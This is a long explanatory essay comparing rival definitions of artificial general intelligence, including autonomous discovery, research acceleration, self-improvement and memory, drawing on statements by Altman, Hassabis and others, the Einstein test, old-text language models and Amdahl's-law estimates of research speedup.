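# Competing definitions of AGI: scientific discovery, faster research, self-improvement and memory

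## What does AGI mean, and where did the rival tests come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Most people who use the term would accept that description, but they disagree on a more precise definition, so they can differ on whether a given system is AGI. Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

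Four tests for AGI come up again and again in the current argument:

- The autonomous-discovery test: a system is AGI if it can make new scientific discoveries without human direction.
- The research-acceleration test: a system is AGI if its use multiplies the rate of scientific discovery by a stated factor, such as four.
- The self-improvement test: a system is AGI only if it can make itself, or its successors, more capable.
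- The memory test: a system is AGI if it keeps and uses what it has learned from one session to the next.

All four are younger than the term itself.

### The origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term, which drew little notice, was in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They would acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and they could replace a human in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

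Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but nobody had anything better, and he began using it well beyond the book. The term appealed partly because it echoed psychology's "general intelligence", the broad ability that psychologists try to estimate with IQ tests.

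Huxiu's Chinese essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) explains the group's motive for coining the term. By 2000, "artificial intelligence" had come to include spam filters and shopping-centre voice guides, and the group wanted a name for the field's original ambition, a machine with the whole of human intelligence. Around 2005, Gubrud joined an online discussion to say that he had used the term first, and Legg recalls that the response was more or less "who are you?"

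Legg, Goertzel and a third researcher, Peter Voss, later defined AGI. In Voss's account, reported by Fortune, it is a system that can learn any mental task a competent person can do, and do it reliably. Learning is prominent in both this early definition, where machines learn tasks, and Gubrud's, where they acquire knowledge, but neither includes scientific discovery.

An older approach was to pick one or a few everyday tasks and treat success at them as proof of general ability. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It also describes the "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The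 autonomous-discovery test applies the same approach to science, and it also assumes that only a general intelligence could do the task.

### How companies took it over

Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which Google now owns, with Demis Hassabis. OpenAI, founded in 2015, made AGI its stated mission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025) that the early recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because saying so was heretical at the time and put off nearly everybody except the people he wanted. Brian Merchant, in an analysis for the AI Now Institute, argues that the term "AGI" helps sustain investment and enterprise sales, and also serves as a marketing and recruitment tool. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the term into a contract. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was describing AGI to reporters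 as more of a spiritual concept.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's own definition kept changing. Its 2018 charter ties AGI to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence*, The Enlightened Spectator's critical history of OpenAI's usage, notes that Altman instead used the phrase "generally smarter than humans" in a 2023 post. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, given to a US Senate committee on 8 May 2025, he called the term weakly defined and described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields".

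In July 2024 OpenAI also shared with Bloomberg an internal scale of five levels. The Enlightened Spectator lists them:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI labels none of the levels AGI. In an interview Bloomberg published in January 2025, Altman said "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". This seems right, since each level matches someone's test. The fourth is close to the two science tests, though "aid in invention" describes a helper more than an independent scientist. No level covers self-improvement or memory. OpenAI had in effect ranked several rival definitions by expected difficulty and declined to say which one counted. This benefits a company because it can report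 progress up the scale without ever having to announce that it has reached AGI.

### What Altman said at the Snowflake Summit

The best-known statement of the two science tests comes from the annual summit of the data company Snowflake in San Francisco. Altman appeared there on 2 June 2025, less than a month after his Senate testimony, with Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy. The moderator, the investor Sarah Guo, asked about AGI.

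In Evans (2025), *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that if you showed the current ChatGPT to people in 2020, just before GPT-3 came out, most would call it AGI for sure. He said that what AGI is mostly doesn't matter, and that definitions differ between people and often change for the same person over time. He cared about the steady rate of progress. But he also said that a system that could either "autonomously discover new science", or be so good a tool that the world's rate of scientific discovery quadrupled, "would satisfy any test I could imagine for an AGI."

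Altman was speaking off the cuff. In the Reuters clip that accompanies The Manila Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 2026 will mark a breakthrough in AI-driven discovery* (2025), he says the rate of discovery "like quadruples or something", so the factor of four deserves little weight. The setting was not neutral either, since both men profit when companies adopt AI quickly, as McKay observes in *Sam Altman and Sridhar Ramaswamy Say the Quiet Part Out Loud*. McKay also reports that Altman said in the same session that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made him "feel the AGI". Altman therefore used three standards in one conversation: what would have impressed people in 2020, what impresses him at work, and what would satisfy any test. This seems to support his remark about the same person.

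The sentence still matters because it joins two different ideas with an "or". The first is a machine that makes discoveries itself, and the second is a tool that people use to make them. A system could pass the second test without discovering anything on its own, as a better microscope might. Altman clearly thought neither test had been met. He bet only that in 2026 agents would begin to help discover new knowledge, in limited cases and small ways.

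TechRadar's *Just do it* reports that Altman acknowledged other people's view of AGI as a system capable of self-improvement, "potentially even consciousness". It doesn't quote him saying this, and Evans's long excerpts contain nothing like it. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) attributes the remark about consciousness to Guo, so TechRadar's reporter probably combined what the two speakers said. Altman did joke about self-improvement. Asked what he would do with a thousand times more computing power, he said he would have the model work on AI research until it had built a much better model, then ask that one what to do with the computing power. McKay's account mentions memory only as part of the infrastructure that makes business systems reliable. Nobody in these accounts suggests that ChatGPT with a memory would be AGI.

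### Who holds the four views

The self-improvement test comes from the debate over "takeoff", which Fortune (2025), reporting on a blog post Altman published the same month, explains as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Takeoff is a forecast event, and it becomes a definition only when someone insists that a system that can't improve itself isn't AGI. Altman was writing about human researchers who use AI to develop better AI, which is more modest than the word "takeoff" suggests. Using AI this way is research acceleration applied to AI itself, so the self-improvement and faster-research tests overlap more than their names imply.

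Hassabis comes closest to backing memory as a test for AGI. In an April 2026 interview that Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) summarises, he named continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended), long-term reasoning and memory as the problems still unsolved on the way to AGI, which he expected around 2030. Altman has moved towards this view since the summit. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* quotes him, in December 2025, on "infinite, perfect memory" as the next big step towards superhuman AI. Both men describe memory as something AI still lacks, but neither claims that adding it to an assistant would be enough to make it AGI.

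Tianqiao Chen, the founder of the Chinese company Shanda Group, advocates the discovery definition more firmly than Altman does. He told a San Francisco symposium in October 2025 that AI will achieve true general intelligence only when it can discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, according to *Tianqiao Chen Unveils Vision of "Discoverative Intelligence" to Redefine AGI* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huxiu attributes the acceleration definition to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. This attribution is loose, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. He prefers "powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

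### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Chen and Altman both point to autonomous discovery, but they make different claims. The example of dogs helps show how the claims differ.

Being a mammal is a necessary condition for being a dog, so any animal that isn't a mammal is ruled out. It isn't a sufficient condition, because cats are mammals too. Being a poodle is sufficient, because every poodle is a dog, but it isn't necessary, and defining a dog as a poodle would wrongly exclude beagles.

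A necessary condition for AGI is one that every AGI must meet, and a sufficient condition is one that only an AGI can meet. Altman's sentence offers sufficient conditions. He will call a system AGI if it discovers science on its own, but a system that doesn't might still qualify some other way. Chen's "only when" makes the same ability necessary, so a system without it isn't AGI, whatever else it can do. Chen would therefore have to exclude a machine that can do any office job competently but has never discovered anything, while Altman could still count it as AGI.

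Memory can also be treated as either a sufficient or a necessary condition for AGI. The test listed above treats it as sufficient, which seems weak because a fairly limited program might keep good records of past sessions. Hassabis's position is that AGI needs memory, whatever else it needs, which is much easier to defend. A good part of the quarrel over whether AGI has arrived probably comes from people mistaking one kind of condition for the other. For example, when someone says that a system can't be AGI while it forgets everything overnight, the reply that memory alone wouldn't make it AGI doesn't contradict them, and both claims can be right.

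### What a definition has to settle

Even when their logic is clear, none of the four sentences is an operational definition, one that states a procedure for deciding whether the term applies. To make them operational, someone has to decide which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, how much it must do alone, whether it may use tools, and who judges.

The historical definitions already differ widely in the tasks they cover. Voss's covers anything cognitive, Gubrud's includes industrial and military operations, the coffee test requires a body, and the science tests cover only the work of scientists.

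The choice of which humans to compare AI with can move the bar just as far. Fortune asks who decides which humans are competent under Voss's definition, and there is no obvious answer. Huxiu reports that a March 2026 Google DeepMind framework, co-authored by Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties and compares the system with ordinary people on each. The autonomous-discovery test implicitly uses working scientists as the standard, since most people never make a scientific discovery and nobody doubts their general intelligence.

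Autonomy is a matter of degree, and how autonomous a system seems depends on how much failure is acceptable. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can work independently for about 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for about 70 minutes if it must succeed 80 per cent of the time. It is also unclear where human direction starts, since a person who chooses a problem and then leaves the machine alone with it for a week has arguably directed the most important step.

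Whether a system passes a test for AGI can depend on whether its tools count. Altman told the Snowflake audience that his ideal was a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, every tool imaginable and a trillion tokens of context. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and context is the text a model can take into account at one time. Such a model would know very little by itself, so it might fail nearly every test alone but pass with its tools and context. Present systems' scores on one set of questions can also differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface, according to Huxiu. Whether tools count nearly decides the result of the memory test, because what looks like an assistant's memory may be in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stored notes and saved state.

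The remaining question is who decides whether a system counts as AGI. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's own board decided, and Huxiu complains more generally that the people who set the standards for AGI are the people trying to build it. An outside judge would need something to measure. A panel of specialists could assess autonomous discovery by examining a single result and how the system reached it. Testing for a quadrupled rate of discovery would require counting the world's discoveries before and after, and nobody keeps an agreed count.

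## Would an AI that makes scientific discoveries on its own be AGI?

A panel deciding whether a system had made a discovery on its own would have to find out who did which part of the work. A discovery takes at least five steps:

1. Choosing a question.
2. Finding an idea, which may be a hypothesis or, in mathematics, a way into a proof.
3. Testing the idea, by experiment or by working the argument out in full.
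4. Judging whether the result holds up.
5. Recognising why it matters.

Hardly any human scientist does all five steps alone. Andrew Wiles gets the credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, although Pierre de Fermat had posed the problem some 350 years earlier and a referee found a serious gap in Wiles's first version. A definition of "autonomous" that required every step would exclude Wiles. A fairer minimum is steps 2 and 3, where the system has to find the idea and carry it through without hints, but people may supply the question and check the answer. Altman's remark at the Snowflake summit leaves open whether he wanted more than that.

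### What AI proved in 2026

A high score on a benchmark of hard questions doesn't count as a discovery, because whoever set the questions already knew the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Models also do well on physics questions, and better than their original scores suggested. Researchers from Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 answers that six widely used physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the models. After they fixed the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as high as 94 per cent, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). These results show skill at answering questions, which a discoverer also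 needs.

In May 2026 AI solved an open problem by refuting a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The Chinese science reporter 张 (2026) writes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?") that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards the result as a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan says the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute-force search. But it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he doesn't put it on Einstein's level.

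The second, more famous case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Engineers have used them since the nineteenth century without knowing whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution in September 2026. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the argument, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language strict enough for a computer program to check every step. After that, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

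*Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". The most striking invention of that month, the Navier–Stokes proof, came from a different model, so it is only indirect evidence about Astra. As evidence about AI in general, it more than meets that standard, since machines found the idea, worked it out and did most of the checking. However, they didn't choose the problem or have to recognise its importance, because the Clay Institute had offered a prize for it 26 years earlier.

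### Laboratory science, and a robot from 2009

Laboratory science has no equivalent of a proof checker. To test whether cells behave as a hypothesis predicts, somebody has to grow them, wait and measure, and the evidence is usually statistical.

AI's best-known successes in natural science are predictions. In an essay on his work at Google DeepMind, Kohli (2026) highlights AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which predicts which new materials would be stable. People set both problems, and laboratories still have to test such predictions. In a 2025 case that comes closer to independent discovery, an AI system given only an introductory briefing proposed a mechanism by which genes spread between bacteria. Its proposal matched results that a human team had obtained but not yet published. The team had chosen the question and already done the experiments, so the AI contributed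 only step 2.

Some groups now want to connect the steps. 张 describes systems in which AI selects and plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI forms new hypotheses from the results. Ross King and colleagues had already described such a machine, the Robot Scientist "Adam", in the journal *Science* in 2009. The AGI Society cites their work as a long-standing benchmark for autonomous discovery.

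Adam worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must contain certain enzymes, because they could see the reactions those enzymes drive, but they didn't know which genes coded for them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other species to propose candidate genes. It then picked yeast strains that lacked those genes, grew them in different nutrients with its own robotic equipment, measured their growth and decided which hypotheses the data supported. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that were new. People loaded supplies, removed waste and later confirmed some of the results by hand.

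| Step | Navier–Stokes proof (2026) | Gene-transfer hypothesis (2025) | Adam (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People |
| Finding the idea | AI | AI | AI |
| Testing it | AI | People | AI |
| Judging the result | AI, then people | People | AI, then people |
| Recognising its importance | People, in advance | People | People |

Adam is a serious problem for the claim that autonomous discovery is sufficient for AGI. Taken literally, Altman's condition had already been met sixteen years before he stated it. Adam discovered new science with less human help than most doctoral students get, but it couldn't hold a conversation, book a train ticket or study a mouse, and nobody thought it was AGI.

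Requiring discoveries bigger than the function of a yeast gene wouldn't fix the test, because a discovery's importance isn't a good guide to the system's generality. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which is about as narrow as Adam. A better test would require the same system to make discoveries in several unrelated fields. A machine that could find a gene, prove a theorem and explain an anomaly in astronomy, each time working out for itself what it needed to learn, would be hard to dismiss as narrow. This version of the test seems sound, but it mainly measures breadth, using the discoveries as evidence.

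### Is asking the question the real test?

People did the first and last steps in every column of the table, and Hassabis thinks choosing the question matters most. In an interview published in Chinese in 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) ("Make AI like Einstein?"), he said the hardest thing in science is asking the right question. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he doesn't consider solving an equation or settling a conjecture enough and wants AI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

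Hassabis's favourite illustration is Go, a game people have studied for thousands of years. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that human players would hardly ever have considered. The move was new, but the rules and aim of the game were fixed. Hassabis would be more impressed by a version of AlphaGo that invented a game as deep and elegant as Go.

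The distinction is real, and it identifies something missing from the proofs of 2026. But a narrow system can also do step 1, so posing questions is no better a test of general intelligence than answering them. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about graphs, the networks of points and lines that mathematicians study. Graffiti could do nothing else, but some of its conjectures were interesting enough that well-known mathematicians, including Erdős, worked on them.

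It is also difficult to separate posing problems from solving them. Quantum theory began with Max Planck's work on the radiation from hot bodies, a problem that another physicist, Gustav Kirchhoff, had posed about forty years before. To solve it, Planck had to assume that energy comes in discrete amounts, given by E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that this assumption, which changed physics, had no place in classical mechanics. The new abstractions that Mullainathan saw in the refutation of Erdős's conjecture are much smaller, but they seem to differ from Planck's idea only in degree.

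Perhaps Hassabis really wants the ability to see that an assumption almost everyone shares is false. A scientist can do this while posing a question or answering one, but it is rarer than either, and people admire Einstein for it.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could reach general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The cutoff is needed because current models' training data already includes relativity, so asking them for the theory wouldn't test whether they could discover it.

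Hassabis has also used another version. In the 新浪网 interview, the cutoff is 1901 and the target is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Hassabis added that a system that could do this could then work on present-day physics, for example by proposing an extension of string theory or a new hypothesis about dark matter. Press reports disagree on which version is the Einstein test. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, gave the 1911 cutoff. Three days later, 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis changes his tune on AGI"), gave 1901, dated the proposal to February, and added Einstein's other famous results of 1905, such as his explanation of the photoelectric effect.

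If an AI is tested on whether it can rediscover relativity, its training cutoff matters. In 1901 physicists believed that light travelled through a medium, the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through it in 1887 by comparing light beams sent in perpendicular directions, but found no difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz rescued the ether by proposing that objects shorten in their direction of travel by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Einstein started instead from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and all of them measure the same speed of light. It follows that two observers can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have the experiment and Lorentz's early work, but it would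 have to work out that the problem was the assumption of absolute time. Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré had already questioned that assumption in print, in 1883 and 1898, but neither had built a new physics by giving it up.

A 1911 cutoff would give the model much more of the answer. By then Einstein had published special relativity and, in 1907, the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. In *LLMs can’t jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity as his main example of a creative leap, and he locates the leap in the equivalence principle. A model trained on texts up to 1911 could read that principle in its training data. It would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein until November 1915 and required the help of the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. That is extremely hard, but it is more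 like the Navier–Stokes proof than like giving up absolute time. A system could therefore pass the 1911 version without resolving Hassabis's doubt about new questions.

Several writers expect current models to fail either way. Zahavy starts from a letter in which Einstein describes discovery as a cycle, with an intuitive jump from experience to axioms and then logical deduction from those axioms. He argues that AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction (formal proof), but lacks abduction (inventing a new hypothesis to explain observations). He disagrees with researchers who think creativity is just very good compression of data, because Einstein had little data to compress. Newton's theory of gravity faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began. Zahavy suggests giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act and see what happens.

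*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a blunter objection, that language models recombine what they have read, while special relativity required abandoning the concepts of 1905 rather than recombining them. A commentator in 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) ("Give AI the world of 1901: could it invent relativity?") argues that a model's sense of what is reasonable comes from its training texts. If most of them discuss why the ether is so hard to detect, the model will propose better ways to detect it. It might list "there is no ether" among fifty hypotheses, but it would have no reason to favor that one. It also has no dissatisfaction of its own to keep it working on the problem.

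The point about betting is the strongest of these. Producing the right hypothesis among fifty is little use without the judgement to pick it out, and Einstein couldn't have relied on experiment to choose in 1905, because Lorentz's theory fitted the same results. The claim that models can't depart from received opinion looks weaker after May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. But departing from received opinion is easier in mathematics, because a counterexample settles the matter at once and nobody has to take a risk on it.

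### Models trained on old books

A few people have tried versions of the test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model, Machina Mirabilis, only on texts from before 1900. He gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's lift thought experiment, which is a large hint. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it couldn't build on the suggestion, and most of its answers failed. Usually it was imitating the style of old physics books.

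*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers raise Hassabis's question about general relativity, but a 1930 cutoff is too late to test it. They instead tested whether models of this kind could write computer programs, which no text of the period could have taught. After seeing a few examples in Python, the models sometimes wrote a correct program, but only a single line or a small change to the examples. The best was a function to decode a cipher, which the model wrote by changing one plus sign to a minus in the encoding function. The makers take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. It may be, but this is a much smaller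 achievement than discovering general relativity.

It is hard to keep later information out of the training data. Some old documents carry the wrong date, and others have modern introductions or footnotes. Talkie picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. While training Talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues also used a modern model, Claude, to rate its answers, and they accept that this shaped Talkie's behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to measure leaks, using questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, later information has leaked in. Even a correct answer about an earlier event could come from a modern account of it. For the Einstein test, one stray paragraph on relativity in the training data would spoil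 the result.

The failures so far are weak evidence against AI. Old text is scarce and badly transcribed. In one of the talkie experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. In April the team was still working towards a model on the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The models that might be able to pass the Einstein test have already been trained on the answer, so the test is fair only for models that are far too weak to have much chance.

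*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how much it helps a model to know the answer already. A 20-billion-parameter model was given pairs of rival explanations from five episodes, three historical and two invented. It had to identify which explanation reinterpreted the subject, as Einstein's did, and which patched up the old view, as Lorentz's did. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the original names, but only 48 per cent, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them with neutral labels. Accuracy on relativity stayed at 100 per cent, because anyone who knows the theory can recognise its algebra under any labels. The model seems to have been remembering answers rather than working them out. That may not explain the whole drop, though, because the model also scored 83 per cent on the invented episodes with their names in place, and it can't have read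 about those before. Meaningful names probably help with reasoning too.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing models in invented worlds with hidden physical laws, alongside historical tests like Hassabis's. No book describes such a world, so even the strongest models can take part. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) applies this idea by splitting discovery in physics into four kinds of reasoning and testing each separately. Mullainathan and his colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave a model the orbits in many simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, to see whether it would find the law. The model learned to predict the orbits but not why they have the shape they do. 张 reports that it produced a different law for each solar system, and that every one was wrong.

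Artificial worlds would also help explain why a system had failed to produce anything to match relativity in the real world. If the system did well in artificial worlds, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that its real-world failure might be partly because the physical theories that remain to be found are too complicated or impossible to test.

### What would convince David Deutsch

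Altman has proposed a version in which nobody yet knows the answer, so it can't have leaked. On 24 September 2025 he was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* recounts how the publisher's head, Mathias Döpfner, surprised him there by bringing in the physicist David Deutsch by video. Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, wrote Altman's favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*. He doubts that anyone can test for AGI the way one tests software.

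Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years "GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. GPT-8 could also tell the story of how it had done it and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

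The physicist David Deutsch cares most about the story behind a discovery. The Decoder quotes his view that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Someone who only turns instructions into results isn't yet thinking in this sense, however good the results are. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet that standard, because its problem came from a list of prizes.

Altman's example has two weaknesses. Quantum gravity is probably the most famous open problem in theoretical physics, so choosing it would show little independence. A language model can also produce a fluent account of its motives whether or not the account is true. A record of the work would be better evidence than such an account, because it could show which problems the system considered, which it dropped, and whether anybody nudged it towards the one it solved.

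Deutsch's criterion may not require a scientific discovery, although Altman's question is about one. Deutsch says we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, and most people's stories contain no scientific discovery. Solving quantum gravity would be one way for a machine to show that it chooses its own problems, but there could be others.

### Could an AGI never discover anything?

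If discovery is necessary for general intelligence, as Chen holds, then the many people who never discover anything don't have it, which is absurd.

Chen could answer that ordinary people have the capacity to make discoveries but lack the training, time or luck. This is probably true of many of them. But then the test is about what a system could do under the right conditions, and a machine that had never discovered anything might also have the capacity. Showing that it did would take other evidence, such as how quickly it learns an unfamiliar subject, and that evidence would be just as good if the machine had discovered nothing.

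Hassabis gave a better defence in the 新浪网 interview, where he said that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so the standard for AGI should be high. He doesn't think doing economically valuable tasks is enough. Kanchwala reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On this view, an AGI should be able to match the best work human brains have done, including the theory of relativity. This view is consistent, but no individual meets its standard. heise online reports that he also mentions Picasso and Mozart, whose work Einstein couldn't have done. A single system that matched the best human in every field would be very close to superintelligence.

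Lorentz is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a general intelligence must be able to pass the Einstein test. He was one of the greatest physicists of his time, knew the Michelson–Morley result, had worked out much of the mathematics that special relativity uses, and had thought about the problem for years before 1905, but he kept the ether in his theory. He was plainly a general intelligence, yet he in effect failed the 1901 version of the test under ideal conditions.

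## How much must AI speed up human research to count as AGI?

The research-acceleration test avoids the argument over who made a discovery, because it measures the pace of research. A system passes if the people who use it make discoveries several times as fast, even if they still choose every question, run every experiment and check every result. A system that makes discoveries itself can still fail. Adam, the yeast robot, worked largely by itself but made no visible difference to the pace of biology.

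### Three, four or ten

Altman has used other figures besides the fourfold rise he mentioned at the Snowflake summit. In late 2024, in an interview quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in scientific AI* (2024), he said that if the world's rate of scientific progress "tripled, maybe even like 10x", it would feel like superintelligence had arrived. About six months later, he set the bar for AGI at a quadrupling. Taken literally, a tripling would have been enough for superintelligence but not for AGI, even though AGI should have the lower bar.

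Amodei also forecasts a speedup close to tenfold. According to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five to ten. But he offers this as a prediction about one area of science, not as a definition of AGI.

None of these figures seems to come from a calculation, but the choice between them matters a lot because a tenfold rise is far more than 2.5 times as hard to achieve as a fourfold one.

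### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project takes a year. AI helps with a share p of that time and makes that share s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s of a year, so the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, whose 1967 argument explains why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI agents. However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), so the work AI doesn't help with limits the overall speedup. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of an AI that does a fifth of the work 20 times as fast. The whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 1.25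 times as fast.

For a fourfold gain, the year's project has to take three months. If AI affects less than 75 per cent of the work, the rest alone takes more than three months, so a fourfold gain is impossible however good the AI is. If p is 90 per cent, the unaffected work takes 0.1 of a year, which leaves 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 of a year for everything else. AI has to do its share six times as fast, since 0.9/6 = 0.15.

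The table gives the value of s that each of Altman's factors would require.

| Share of research time AI affects (p) | s for a tripling | s for a quadrupling | s for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 80% | 6 | 16 | Impossible |
| 90% | 3.9 | 6 | Impossible |
| 95% | 3.4 | 4.8 | 19 |

The gene-transfer hypothesis from the previous section shows how s can be huge while S is modest. Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist system produced five candidate explanations in two days and ranked first the one that the human team had spent nearly ten years establishing. Having that explanation at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to do the experiments, because without them it was only one of five guesses.

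The formula simplifies real research. Scientists do several things at once, so a faster step may save no time if its output has to wait for a machine. A laboratory with very good simulations may also need fewer experiments, but the formula doesn't allow more of one kind of work to make up for a shortage of another.

The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this kind of substitution in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where the rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. With the strictest bottlenecks, his equation reduces to the formula above, except that s measures cost-effectiveness instead of speed. With looser ones (when his bottleneck parameter, θ, is −1), the ceiling becomes 1/(1 − p)², and very good AI could quadruple the rate by taking over only half the tasks. The 75 per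 cent threshold therefore holds only where the bottlenecks are strict, and how strict they are probably varies by field.

### What scientists gain now

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

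Those hours give a rough multiplier for research speed. If a scientist works 45 hours a week and the same work now takes 38, the speed-up is 45/38, or about 1.18. This assumes that scientists estimate their savings correctly, that the hours they put back into research are as productive as the rest, and that working time is what limits discovery.

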